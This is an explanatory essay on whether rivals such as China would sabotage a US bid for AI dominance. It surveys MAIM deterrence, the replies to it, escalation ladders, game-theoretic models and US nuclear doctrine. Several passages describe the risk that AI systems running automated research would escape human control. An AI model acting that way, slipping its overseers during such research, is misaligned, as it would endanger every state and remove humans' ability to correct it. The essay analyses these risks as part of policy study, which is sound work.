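# Would Rivals Sabotage a Bid for AI Dominance? The Replies of Dominance Advocates

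## What is the preventive-sabotage objection, and who has answered it?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some American strategists want the United States, alone or with its allies, to build it first and turn the head start into a lead that no rival can close. A bid for dominance is an attempt by one state to gain a lasting lead in AI that leaves rivals unable to resist, and dominance advocates are the people who recommend such a bid. The preventive-sabotage objection is that rivals, especially China, would notice the project and disable it before it succeeded, leaving the country that attempted it with a wrecked programme and perhaps a war.

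In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China, came close to proposing such a bid. The first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress should fund a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence. It asked for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX" rating, the highest priority the Pentagon can attach to an order, on items in the AI supply chain. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report. Their stated goal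 was American leadership in AGI, but the recommendation leaves open how long the lead should last and what the United States would do with it, and the Chinese government would have little reason to assume the most benign interpretation.

### Why a rival would strike first

Four months later Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that gave the objection its usual form. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems. The three criticised, among other things, what they called the Monopoly strategy, a crash programme by a single government to reach superintelligence first. They pictured the programme in a desert compound, which the commission had not recommended. They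 objected that such a plan assumes rivals will do nothing while the balance of power shifts permanently against them.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* states the objection in its simplest form. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, and could then undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger every state, including itself. Because the rivals are in danger either way, they have a reason to threaten or sabotage the project, however competent they think its builders are.

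Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the same centre, later argued in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that rivals have reason to fear a superintelligence even if its makers keep control of it. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers, they wrote, could develop and field new missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than others could keep up. They thought this might undo nuclear deterrence and give the state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could not effectively resist. In their view, the most likely way to get one is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully automated AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Two countries only months apart could end up very far apart in capability if one automated its research first and its progress then sped up.

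Promises would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence was for peaceful purposes only. This is a commitment problem, in which a state that expects to grow stronger cannot bind itself not to use that strength later. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, raised the same difficulty in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 survey of the debate ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). He found it hard to imagine anything Washington could say beforehand that would still bind it once it held a decisive advantage, because the normal means of international pressure would no longer work.

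Rivals have a separate motive for sabotage in the risk of loss of control, meaning an AI system that its makers cannot correct or stop. During a recursion, AI systems would have wide freedom to design their successors, with very little human oversight. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore expected that even a country's allies would be gravely worried to see it begin one. Because a recursion could lead to either American dominance or loss of control, a foreign government can decide that the research has to stop without first working out whether American engineers will be able to control the AI.

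Sabotage on these grounds would be a preventive attack, which aims to stop a future shift in power, rather than a pre-emptive one, which responds to an imminent attack. Hendrycks and Khoja blur this distinction when they speak of pre-emption, call a rival's sole possession of superintelligence an imminent threat, and defend the threat of sabotage as self-defence. The wording matters because governments find it much easier to justify striking first when an attack is hours away than when the balance of power may turn against them in a few years.

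The United States and Russia might also sabotage a rival's project. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed that restates the paper's case, says the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching superintelligence first. Russia, with little chance of winning the race, might respond to an American project in the same way, and Delaney thought it might have more reason to do so than China, which can at least compete. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to reach a related conclusion in "The Manhattan Trap". According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they concluded that a race to superintelligence would raise the risk of great-power conflict and of losing control of AI systems, and would undermine liberal democracy.

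### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues ranked the possible hostile acts by severity on an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, by which a state learns what its rival is building and how far along it is. The second is covert sabotage, in which the attacker degrades the project and conceals its role. The third is overt cyberattack, in which the attacker no longer hides and accepts that the damage will be visible. The fourth is kinetic attack, which uses physical force such as a drone or missile strike. The highest is broader hostilities, in which the conflict spreads to the rival's assets outside AI and may end in general war.

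An escalation ladder like this gives a threatened government choices between doing nothing and going to war. Hendrycks and Khoja argued that a state can also use an early, limited act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a red line, meaning it has done something the state had said, or let others believe, would trigger a response. Delaney's own list extends to attacks on individual researchers and the use of nuclear weapons, though he judged the more severe acts far less likely.

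The plausibility of the objection depends on how serious the predicted interference is. Few people doubt the espionage. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study of how a national superintelligence programme might work, Harris and Harris (2025) judged that China's Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab, though they relied on interviews with mostly unnamed insiders. But spying alone would not stop a project. Delaney counted the prediction of sabotage as correct only if attacks delayed American AI by at least six months. Predicting a delay that long is much bolder than predicting that some foreign service will tamper with an American data centre, which is easy to believe. Even a six-month delay would not defeat a bid for dominance if the leader were further ahead than that.

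### What MAIM predicts and what it recommends

Hendrycks and colleagues called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states hold back from bids for dominance because each can sabotage the other's AI projects. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side launches its nuclear weapons because the other could still destroy it in return. But mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a rival sabotages the project before it reaches its goal. Hendrycks and Khoja compared this with American action to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The bidder is supposed to be deterred by the prospect of spending a fortune on something that a rival will break.

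The original paper contains both a forecast and a piece of advice, and early readers had trouble telling them apart. Wildeford and Delaney were among those who complained about this, in their 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, which addressed only the forecast. Delaney later separated the two claims. In his wording, the descriptive claim is that the United States will not develop superintelligence unilaterally, because of sabotage or the threat of it. The normative claim is that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to raise their AI capabilities slowly and together, with both still under threat of sabotage, and that people of goodwill should try to bring this about.

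An anonymous commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay puts the advice more starkly, saying that states should work to keep their AI projects mutually vulnerable, even as the technology changes. In practice that could mean keeping computing in a few large sites, letting rivals know what is in them, and not armouring them too heavily. The Center for AI Safety adds that data centres should be far from cities, so that an attack on one is less likely to escalate into a wider conflict. Delaney argues that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want American labs to stop short of the highest grade of cybersecurity, since a rival that can see into a project and hack it has less need of missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff will hold for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence that each side can verify.

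The forecast of sabotage can be right even if the advice based on it is wrong. A strategist who expects Chinese sabotage may conclude that the United States should bury its data centres and keep racing. Another may think sabotage is unlikely but wish it were more likely, believing that nothing else would slow the race.

### Who seeks dominance and who only doubts the deterrence scheme

Much of the published criticism of MAIM comes from people who are not dominance advocates, so it is easy to credit the advocates with arguments they never made.

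Leopold Aschenbrenner is one of the best-known advocates of AI dominance. Harris and Harris recount that OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he had written an internal memo criticising the company's security. That June he published a manifesto arguing that superintelligence might well arrive before the end of the decade. He wants a coalition of democracies under American leadership to reach it first, with a comfortable lead. He expected all sides to have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computing before it got too far ahead.

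The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris wrote *America's Superintelligence Project* after spending a year on the question and interviewing more than a hundred specialists. Their firm, Gladstone AI, consults for the American government on the security implications of AI, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. They want a decisive and possibly permanent American advantage, yet they also supply some of the most vivid testimony for the objection. National security professionals described to them a "very real possibility" in which an American lab comes close to superintelligence and China notices and steals what it needs to reproduce the work. China then begins to sabotage the lab in ways it can deny, and hands the stolen technology to its own leading companies to finish.

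Harris and Harris take this as a reason to secure the project from the ground up, with new data centres, rather than abandon it. They would also combine it with operations to disrupt similar projects abroad, so the United States would be doing some sabotage of its own. They concede that superintelligence may be impossible to control. Better security would not address that half of the dilemma, so a rival would still have reason to fear even a perfectly guarded American project.

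Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is closer to the advocates than to the sceptics because he argues that democracies should hold the lead over authoritarian states. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a separate forecast of his that, because AI can help to make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". They use it as evidence that the leading companies expect a recursion.

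The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the MAIM paper in the month it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. They also doubted that it would deter, because a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it may as well take the chance. Mueller and Mazarr have since proposed alternatives, neither of which is a plan for dominance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making AI systems and the industry around them more resilient, and they treat an all-out race as a danger to the United States. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive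 war.

At IAPS, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt the forecast. Their essay sketches how the United States might refuse to live under MAIM, by committing in advance to massive retaliation, hardening its AI projects, and making it hard for an enemy to judge where and when to strike. This is about as clear an outline of a dominance strategy's defences as any published, but Wildeford and Delaney do not endorse it. They call it risky, note that it keeps open the option of a decisive American victory, and say they do not know whether the country should give in to MAIM or resist it. In his later survey, Delaney similarly warns that he does not hold all the arguments he collects.

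The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could escape human control, is further still from advocating dominance. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) opens with co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, whose signatories would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. MIRI argues that MAIM needs changes before it could meet the conditions for deterrence.

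### The replies

The replies to the objection come from both camps.

- Rivals will not strike, because an attack on American AI could bring retaliation and even nuclear war; Wildeford and Delaney argue this as sceptics of MAIM.
- The United States can protect its computing well enough for sabotage to fail, a course that Harris and Harris recommend and Wildeford and Delaney only describe.
- China is racing in any case, as Harris and Harris maintain, so American restraint would not end the race.
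- Restraint would hand dominance to an authoritarian state, a danger that Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the Harris brothers all press.
- A leading country can avoid giving rivals a reason or a moment to strike, either by credible assurances or by advancing in steps too small to provoke anyone, and Delaney reports both ideas.
- Predicting sabotage may help to cause it, a worry that builds on Wildeford and Delaney's observation that governments still regard missile strikes on data centres as beyond the pale.

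## What has to be true for sabotage to stop a bid for AI dominance?

For sabotage to stop an American bid for dominance, China has to fear the outcome, do something effective about it, and find that Washington gives way. Delaney framed these as three premises. He gave each one a probability, on the assumption that those before it held:

- China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
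- China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a third world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which he took as the chance that threatened and actual sabotage will slow AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly by much longer. The figures are one analyst's judgement, not based on a model or data. They are still useful, because anyone who thinks the objection is much stronger or weaker than this has to say which premise he got wrong.

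### Would China expect disempowerment?

Delaney defined near-total disempowerment as the fall of the Communist Party or the loss of China's status as a great power. The size of the American lead would determine whether this happened. If Chinese AI stayed nearly as good as American AI, China could reach superintelligence a little late and lose almost nothing. He expected any rapid widening of the lead through automated research to take months or years, which would give Chinese intelligence time to notice. He stopped at 70% partly because the Chinese establishment may find talk of decisive advantages too futuristic. He also noted that influential people in China seemed more doubtful than their American counterparts that language models would lead to superintelligence.

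Two readers who commented on his survey disagreed with his figure, one thinking it too low and the other too high. The first put it at 90%, expecting that AI able to hack on its own or help make biological weapons would alarm Beijing well before superintelligence arrived. The second argued that the decision would fall to ageing officials who had risen through the party, and that Chinese technology bosses could always assure them the country was only a little behind.

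Chinese leaders might also be wrong to expect disempowerment. The political scientist James Fearon argues that they would be wrong in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). In his view, AI could cancel nuclear deterrence only by making possible a first strike that destroyed all of an opponent's nuclear weapons, or by providing a near-perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles almost at once. It would involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate its chance of success. A perfect missile shield would not stop bombs that an enemy had already smuggled into the country. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose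 economy is minuscule beside America's but whose nuclear weapons prevent Washington from safely invading it or coercing it into giving them up.

This removes much of the reason to fear conquest. It does less to reassure a government that fears losing its rank as a great power, since American economic growth could cause that without any invasion. Fearon also takes no position on AI systems that pursue aims of their own, so a rival that fears loss of control still has a reason to act.

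Leaders' beliefs may matter more than what is technically possible. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, points out that if Beijing thought the Americans were close to being able to launch a disarming strike, it could attack even if such a strike were impossible. Mistaken beliefs could also make China more relaxed. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let American companies make the advances and follow close behind, confident that China would put the results to better use. They would then want to spy on American labs rather than sabotage them, because sabotage would damage the work they hoped to copy.

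### Would China act, and would Washington give way?

The case for expecting sabotage is that governments put their own survival first and will run large risks to protect it. Delaney countered that China might be held back by fear of retaliation, confidence that it could catch up, and the novelty of attacking another country's civilian AI industry. He thought the strategic logic was strong but that Chinese institutions would find it hard to take the first step. That step would be much easier if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

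His 60% covers any sabotage, from hacking to missiles, that causes a delay of at least six months, so it doesn't show how much the likelihood varies with the type of attack. The reader who gave 90% for Chinese fears put the chance of hacking and other low-level sabotage at about 95%, and the chance of direct strikes at about 20%.

Delaney saw reasons for the United States to back down. He argued that American voters care little about a decisive advantage but would care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. He also expected that a China frightened enough to attack would be willing to limit its own AI, which would make a settlement easier to accept. A president could present the retreat as a response to America's own safety worries. But hawks might call any deal a surrender. American leaders might also mistake Chinese threats for a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" that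 came to nothing.

### What the 25% leaves out

Delaney called his premises "largely independent" before multiplying their probabilities. Multiplying is valid even without independence, provided each figure is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones are true. If each figure were instead estimated without regard to the other premises, the chance that all three are true could be anywhere from zero to 60%, depending on how much they tend to occur together.

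Treating the probabilities as independent becomes a bigger problem when someone uses them to judge a policy. Suppose the United States promised massive retaliation, and this cut the chance that it would back down from 60% to 40%. If nothing else changed, the product would fall from 25% to about 17%. But Delaney himself noted that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. If the promise also cut the chance of Chinese sabotage to 40%, the product would fall to about 11%. Other factors would move the probabilities in opposite directions. A longer American lead would frighten China more, but Washington would also see the prize as closer and find retreat harder to accept.

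The reader with the higher estimates gave a 70% chance of American acquiescence. Multiplying that reader's estimates gives about 60% for low-level sabotage. With the 20% figure for direct strikes, the product is about 13%, though the reader calculated 17%. The reader also warned that the premises were highly correlated, since if China keeps up a hacking campaign, it can probably see that the campaign is working.

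Delaney's premise about sabotage already includes the six-month delay, so on his figures the chance that Chinese attacks cause such a delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that they do so and Washington then gives way. The calculation also leaves out the case in which deterrence works best. If the United States never races because it expects sabotage, no attack takes place, and the premise about sabotage is false even though the threat has succeeded. Dominance advocates therefore cannot treat the remaining 75% as the chance that a bid would succeed, because it includes futures in which sabotage delays the programme by a year and futures in which the programme never starts.

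### Why China might not wait: the commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why they may fail. Each side may have private knowledge of its own strength or resolve and a motive to bluff about it. Or they may have no way to hold each other to a good bargain, which is called a commitment problem. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both ideas to superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem is the greater danger.

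Fearon's model has a rising state and a declining one, which divide some benefit, such as territory, again and again. In each round the rising state makes a demand, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Both know that the rising state would win a war today with probability p₁, and from the next round onwards with a higher probability, p₂. Once it is stronger, it will demand everything that its new strength can secure. The most it can do to buy peace now is to hand over the whole of the present round's benefit. If the shift in power is large enough, one generous round cannot make up for all the poor ones to come, and the declining state does better to fight at once. It will do so whenever

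δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is the declining state's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much both states care about the future.

The declining state in this model attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects an invasion. Each side understands the other's motives perfectly, but the declining state cannot trust the rising state to keep a bargain, because the rising state will have an incentive to break it once it is stronger. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, which feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger it would have had every reason to push harder, so the promise was not worth making. Fearon adds that Germany's fear probably did not cause the war by itself, though it made Berlin much more willing to risk one.

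Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalised the argument: bargaining fails when power shifts, within a single round, by more than the two sides would save by avoiding a fight. In one version of his model, war permanently destroys a fraction d of whatever the two states are dividing. For governments that care about the distant future, a preventive war pays if

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning. To take invented numbers, if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to justify it. If war would destroy half, no shift is enough, because Δ would have to be greater than 1. A nuclear war that ruined most of both countries would never be worth starting on this reckoning, however fast American AI advanced. The commitment problem can therefore explain why China would want to act early, but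 it justifies only those actions that are likely to cost far less than a nuclear war.

The theory also suggests two ways to avoid a preventive attack. A rising state can give away or limit some of its new strength, as victorious powers in classical European diplomacy sometimes did when they let their rivals make compensating gains. Fearon also noted that if the declining state could bind itself to fight later rather than give in, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would not need to attack now. A nuclear arsenal that could survive an American first strike would come close to binding China in this way. If his later chapter is right that superintelligence will not eliminate such arsenals, the motive for sabotage is weaker than the MAIM paper supposed.

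### When is an attack worth the risk?

Whether a frightened rival attacks will depend on the attack it has in mind. In the simplest terms, striking is better than doing nothing when

q × s × D > e × W

Here q is the rival's estimate of the chance that the bidder will dominate it, and s is the chance that sabotage would prevent this. D is how bad domination would be, e is the chance that the attack leads to war, and W is how bad the war would be. The numbers below are only illustrative and use q = 0.5, D = 100 and W = 150.

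| Attack | s | e | Expected gain (q × s × D) | Expected cost (e × W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 3 |
| Missile strike | 0.6 | 0.3 | 30 | 45 |

Covert sabotage is worthwhile even though it would probably fail, because it is so unlikely to start a war. It would remain worthwhile as long as q stayed above 0.15. The missile strike is three times as likely to work but is worthwhile only if q is above 0.75. Mueller argues similarly, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a poor chance of success is little reason to hold back from an attack that costs almost nothing, and that some ways of attacking AI need only a very small investment.

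Even when a missile strike is better than doing nothing, covert sabotage may be better still. On these numbers, even a rival that was certain of coming under American domination would prefer covert sabotage, with a net gain of 17 against 15 for missiles. But if the bidder improved only its cybersecurity, it could push a desperate government towards missiles, the more dangerous option. If covert sabotage's chance of success fell from 0.2 to 0.05, a rival with q at 0.9 would gain 1.5 from covert sabotage and 9 from missiles.

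The result also depends on how leaders compare the two disasters. In the example, war is 1.5 times as bad as domination. If China's leaders thought the two equally bad, because either would end their rule, a missile strike would break even at q = 0.5.

Each kind of reply to the objection changes a different part of the inequality. The threat of retaliation raises e and W, and hardened or scattered computing lowers s. Believable assurances, or a rival's confidence that it could keep up, would lower q or D. An advocate does not have to win on every term, but a change that stops missiles may leave hacking as attractive as before. The term s is the chance of preventing domination, not the chance of causing damage, so a delay shorter than the bidder's lead would add little to it.

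### How far does the comparison with nuclear deterrence go?

Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make nuclear retaliation close to certain and asked whether AI sabotage has them too. They found that it lacks four and may lack the other three.

| Nuclear deterrence | AI sabotage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an unmistakable red line | AI advances gradually, with no obvious point at which to respond | Missing |
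| The victim can see the attack coming | Developers may hide or disperse a project, and outsiders may misjudge even an open one | Missing |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods | Missing |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Nobody knows what an attack by advanced AI could disable | In doubt |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | The victim can rebuild data centres or move its training elsewhere | In doubt |
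| The weapons do not act on their own | AI systems might escape control | In doubt |
| Both sides understand all of this | Few governments yet think in these terms | Missing |

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the comparison applies the wrong test. They argued that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, so a rival does not need forces that can survive a first strike. Attribution is also unnecessary, because the prospect of losing an expensive project to sabotage can deter a government even if it would never learn who was responsible. They added that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though conditions have often fallen short of its textbook assumptions.

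The reply addresses some of the items on the list. Surviving a first strike doesn't matter if the saboteur moves first, and the danger of AI escaping control gives rivals more reason to act. Difficult attribution even helps a saboteur, because the United States would find it harder to retaliate against an attacker it could not identify. This lowers e in the inequality above.

But anonymity also weakens sabotage as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited sabotage to show a government that it has gone too far, which won't work if engineers cannot tell whether a failed training run was an attack or which country was behind it. Covert sabotage can still slow a project, but a rival that wants to send a warning has to let the target work out who sent it and then face the consequences.

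The reply also does not address Wildeford and Delaney's main worry, which is that the United States could retaliate and that fear of this might stop China from attacking. They did not claim that China must be able to retaliate. Pre-emption does depend on how visible the project is, how clear the red line is and how likely an attack is to succeed, and AI projects compare badly with a nuclear launch on all three.

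### Can a threat to destroy a programme deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr had a more basic doubt about MAIM. They argued that a government loses its programme even if it obeys the threat, so it has nothing to lose by racing.

The argument is sound if a government can only race or give up, but it may have a third choice, a slower programme that rivals would tolerate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that superintelligence is worth 100 to the United States, the slower programme is worth 40, and what remains of a crash programme after a rival wrecks it is worth 10. If sabotage has a probability s of success, racing is worth 100 × (1 − s) + 10 × s on average, which is less than 40 only if s is more than two-thirds. If the slower programme were worth only 10, racing would be the better choice unless sabotage were certain to succeed. Rehman and colleagues describe this second case.

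The dispute therefore depends on what a government could keep if it held back. Hendrycks and Khoja would limit the threat of sabotage to especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so a government that gave those up could continue its other AI development. That could make restraint valuable enough for deterrence to work, provided that both the United States and China held back. If the United States stopped and China carried on, restraint could lead to Chinese dominance and do the United States more harm than good.

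Even with the third choice, sabotage must be very likely to succeed to deter the bid. Neither the covert sabotage nor the missile strike in the earlier example would succeed two times in three. If both sets of numbers hold, the rival gains by covert sabotage and the bidder gains by racing anyway, so neither side's threats prevent a conflict.

The argument also undermines American threats to retaliate. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller observes that a state losing the race might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen", letting the Americans destroy its weaker AI programme in return for the chance to destroy the American one. He concludes that retaliation would have to hurt the attacker more than losing its own AI sector would. Such threats are harder to believe, because carrying them out would also do more harm to the United States.

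### Abecassis's conditions for deterrence

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, writing for himself and not for the institute, set out a fuller test with seven conditions for deterrence. Every route to the forbidden result has to cross the red line, and the state making the threat has to be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. That state also needs the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm has to outweigh what the target hopes to gain, and the target has to be a government that responds to expected harms and benefits.

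He thought red lines were MAIM's weakest point, but he also doubted that sabotage would work. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could go back to an earlier saved version. In the tabletop exercises he knew of, in which players act out an AI race, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both but stopped neither. He had not yet seen hacking or even missile strikes halt AI development in a game, though he admitted that the sample was small. Real governments might behave differently from players, but the games illustrate a gap in the objection, because sabotage that slows both countries equally delays superintelligence but leaves the leader ahead.

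This affects what kind of deterrence is possible. If sabotage could reliably stop a project, threatening it would be deterrence by denial, which analysts usually regard as more stable than deterrence by punishment. If sabotage only causes delay, it looks like a weak deterrent to a state that hopes for lasting dominance. Abecassis concluded that a rival would probably have to add deterrence by punishment and threaten targets unrelated to AI. Those threats carry a much higher risk of war.

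Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A government determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. Attacks of rising severity would show it how strongly other states objected. If it continued, those states would know its intentions and could justify harsher measures. Hendrycks and Khoja did not believe that any government expecting such a response would race regardless. Most of these points support only the claim that sabotage would make a bid slower and more expensive. The claim that sabotage would make the bid fail depends on the harsher measures, and the dispute is over whether China would dare to take them.

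Abecassis did grant that governments often dislike risk, which helps MAIM. A government might refuse a gamble with a high chance of wasting an enormous investment even when the average return looked good, and that would lower the two-thirds standard in the example above. He was reluctant to rely on this, because fear or ambition can lead governments to take risks they would normally refuse. In the United States, moreover, private companies are the ones racing, and officials may let them continue for fear of hurting the country's chance to win.

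His remedy was to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, where foreign governments could see a violation and stop it. But an earlier line forbids more, and the less AI a country may keep in return for its restraint, the less it has to lose.

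## Would fear of nuclear escalation keep a rival from attacking data centres?

The attacks most likely to stop an American AI project, such as missile strikes on its data centres, would hit the territory of a nuclear power. The argument is that rivals may fear American superintelligence, but they will fear a war with the United States more. Wildeford and Delaney, writing as doubters of MAIM, suggested that China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

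### Why a missile strike could start a war

Delaney noted that rivals with nuclear weapons have so far avoided any major direct war with one another. He added that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it may look more hostile than its planners intended. A data centre that trains a new model may share power lines with neighbouring centres that process bank payments or military intelligence. Chinese planners could intend a strike on it as a limited act against one project, while Washington could see it as the start of a general attack on the United States.

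China could not expect to escape blame for an attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller observes that American sensors would trace an aerial bombardment and that very few states could carry one out. He also doubts that a small strike would achieve much, since crippling the large American AI industry by force would take more than "a few low-casualty pinpricks". An attacker therefore probably could not halt American AI development without a strike large enough to look like an act of war.

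A crash programme like the one the congressional commission proposed could make that choice easier for the attacker, because it might put the most important computing in a few places. Delaney thinks AI computing is already very centralised and fairly easy to destroy. If he is right, dominance advocates who rely on fear of escalation have a reason to spread the project out, apart from any protection this gives.

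A government considering a missile strike would also struggle to know when to launch it. One reader of Delaney's survey pointed out that even the Americans would not know how far they were from fully automated research, or how quickly it would lead to superintelligence. China might have to attack before it had any evidence of harm, and few leaders would risk a war without such evidence.

### Could a conventional missile be taken for a nuclear one?

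Delaney suggests in a footnote that China has a special reason to avoid missiles. Its DF-41 and DF-5B missiles can reach the United States, but China does not seem able to use them for a strike that the Americans would recognise as non-nuclear. Washington might mistake a conventional attack on a data centre for a nuclear one and respond accordingly.

American officials treat both the DF-5 and the DF-41 as nuclear missiles. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads U.S. Strategic Command, listed them among China's nuclear forces in testimony reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation* (2026), citing up to 50 silos for the DF-5 and a growing number of mobile DF-41s. Satellites can detect the heat of a launch and radar can track the missile, but neither can show what kind of warhead it carries. Delaney's point is therefore sound for these two missiles. It may not hold for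 every Chinese missile, since the Pentagon said in its 2023 report on the Chinese military that China might be exploring conventionally armed intercontinental missiles. If China fielded a type that it never armed with nuclear warheads, and the Americans believed this, they would be less likely to mistake its launch for a nuclear attack.

Ambiguity would not make a nuclear reply automatic either. A handful of missiles could not disarm the United States. Correll said that its missile submarines are the part of its nuclear force most likely to survive an attack and provide 70% of its day-to-day nuclear capability. A president could therefore wait for the missiles to land before deciding what to do. China also promised in a 2019 policy paper, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), never to use nuclear weapons first "at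 any time and under any circumstances". American commanders might not trust that promise, but it is one reason to hesitate. The danger of a mistake would be greater if China launched dozens of missiles, or aimed at the data centres of northern Virginia, a few minutes' drive from an airport that serves Washington.

An attacker could also avoid the problem by not using long-range missiles. Nobody would mistake small drones launched from a lorry inside the United States for a nuclear attack, and Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to hit its airfields. The risk that a missile will be mistaken for a nuclear strike deters missile attacks on data centres, but not other physical attacks.

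### What American nuclear doctrine says

The United States has long refused to rule out a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks. The first Trump administration said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that the "extreme circumstances" in which it might use nuclear weapons could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* contrasts this wording with that of the 2010 review. The 2018 review listed attacks on civilian infrastructure as one example, and a missile campaign against data centres and power stations would fit that description.

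The Biden administration kept much of this position in 2022. It rejected both a no-first-use policy and a "sole purpose" policy, under which nuclear weapons would serve only to deter or answer nuclear attacks. Its review kept a role for nuclear weapons against "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks", quoted in The Blaze's *Pentagon changes postwar policy to allow nuclear strikes against non-nuclear threats*.

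The second Trump administration has not changed the policy. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, told senators in March 2026 that he thought the first Trump term's version was "very good" and that there would be no formal posture review. Later that month Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary in charge of nuclear deterrence, told a House subcommittee that the arsenal must deter "nuclear and non-nuclear strategic attacks on the American homeland". The Pentagon did begin a less formal review of its nuclear strategy, but Correll said in August that the policy on when the United States might use nuclear weapons had not changed, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Arms Control Association (2026), which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, said this reaffirmed that Washington would consider using them first, in an emergency, against a non-nuclear strategic attack.

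None of these officials said whether destroying data centres would count. The policy allows an American president to respond with nuclear weapons but does not require it, so Chinese planners cannot rule out a nuclear response.

### Would a promise of severe retaliation be believed?

If the American government wanted more certainty, it could announce that it would retaliate severely for any attack on its AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney included such a pledge in the strategy they sketched for resisting MAIM. They thought this strategy was not obviously riskier than living under MAIM without firm agreement on red lines. In his later survey, Delaney lists the pledge as an option for people who prefer an American race over MAIM. He adds that it would also suit anyone strongly opposed to China controlling a large share of the future.

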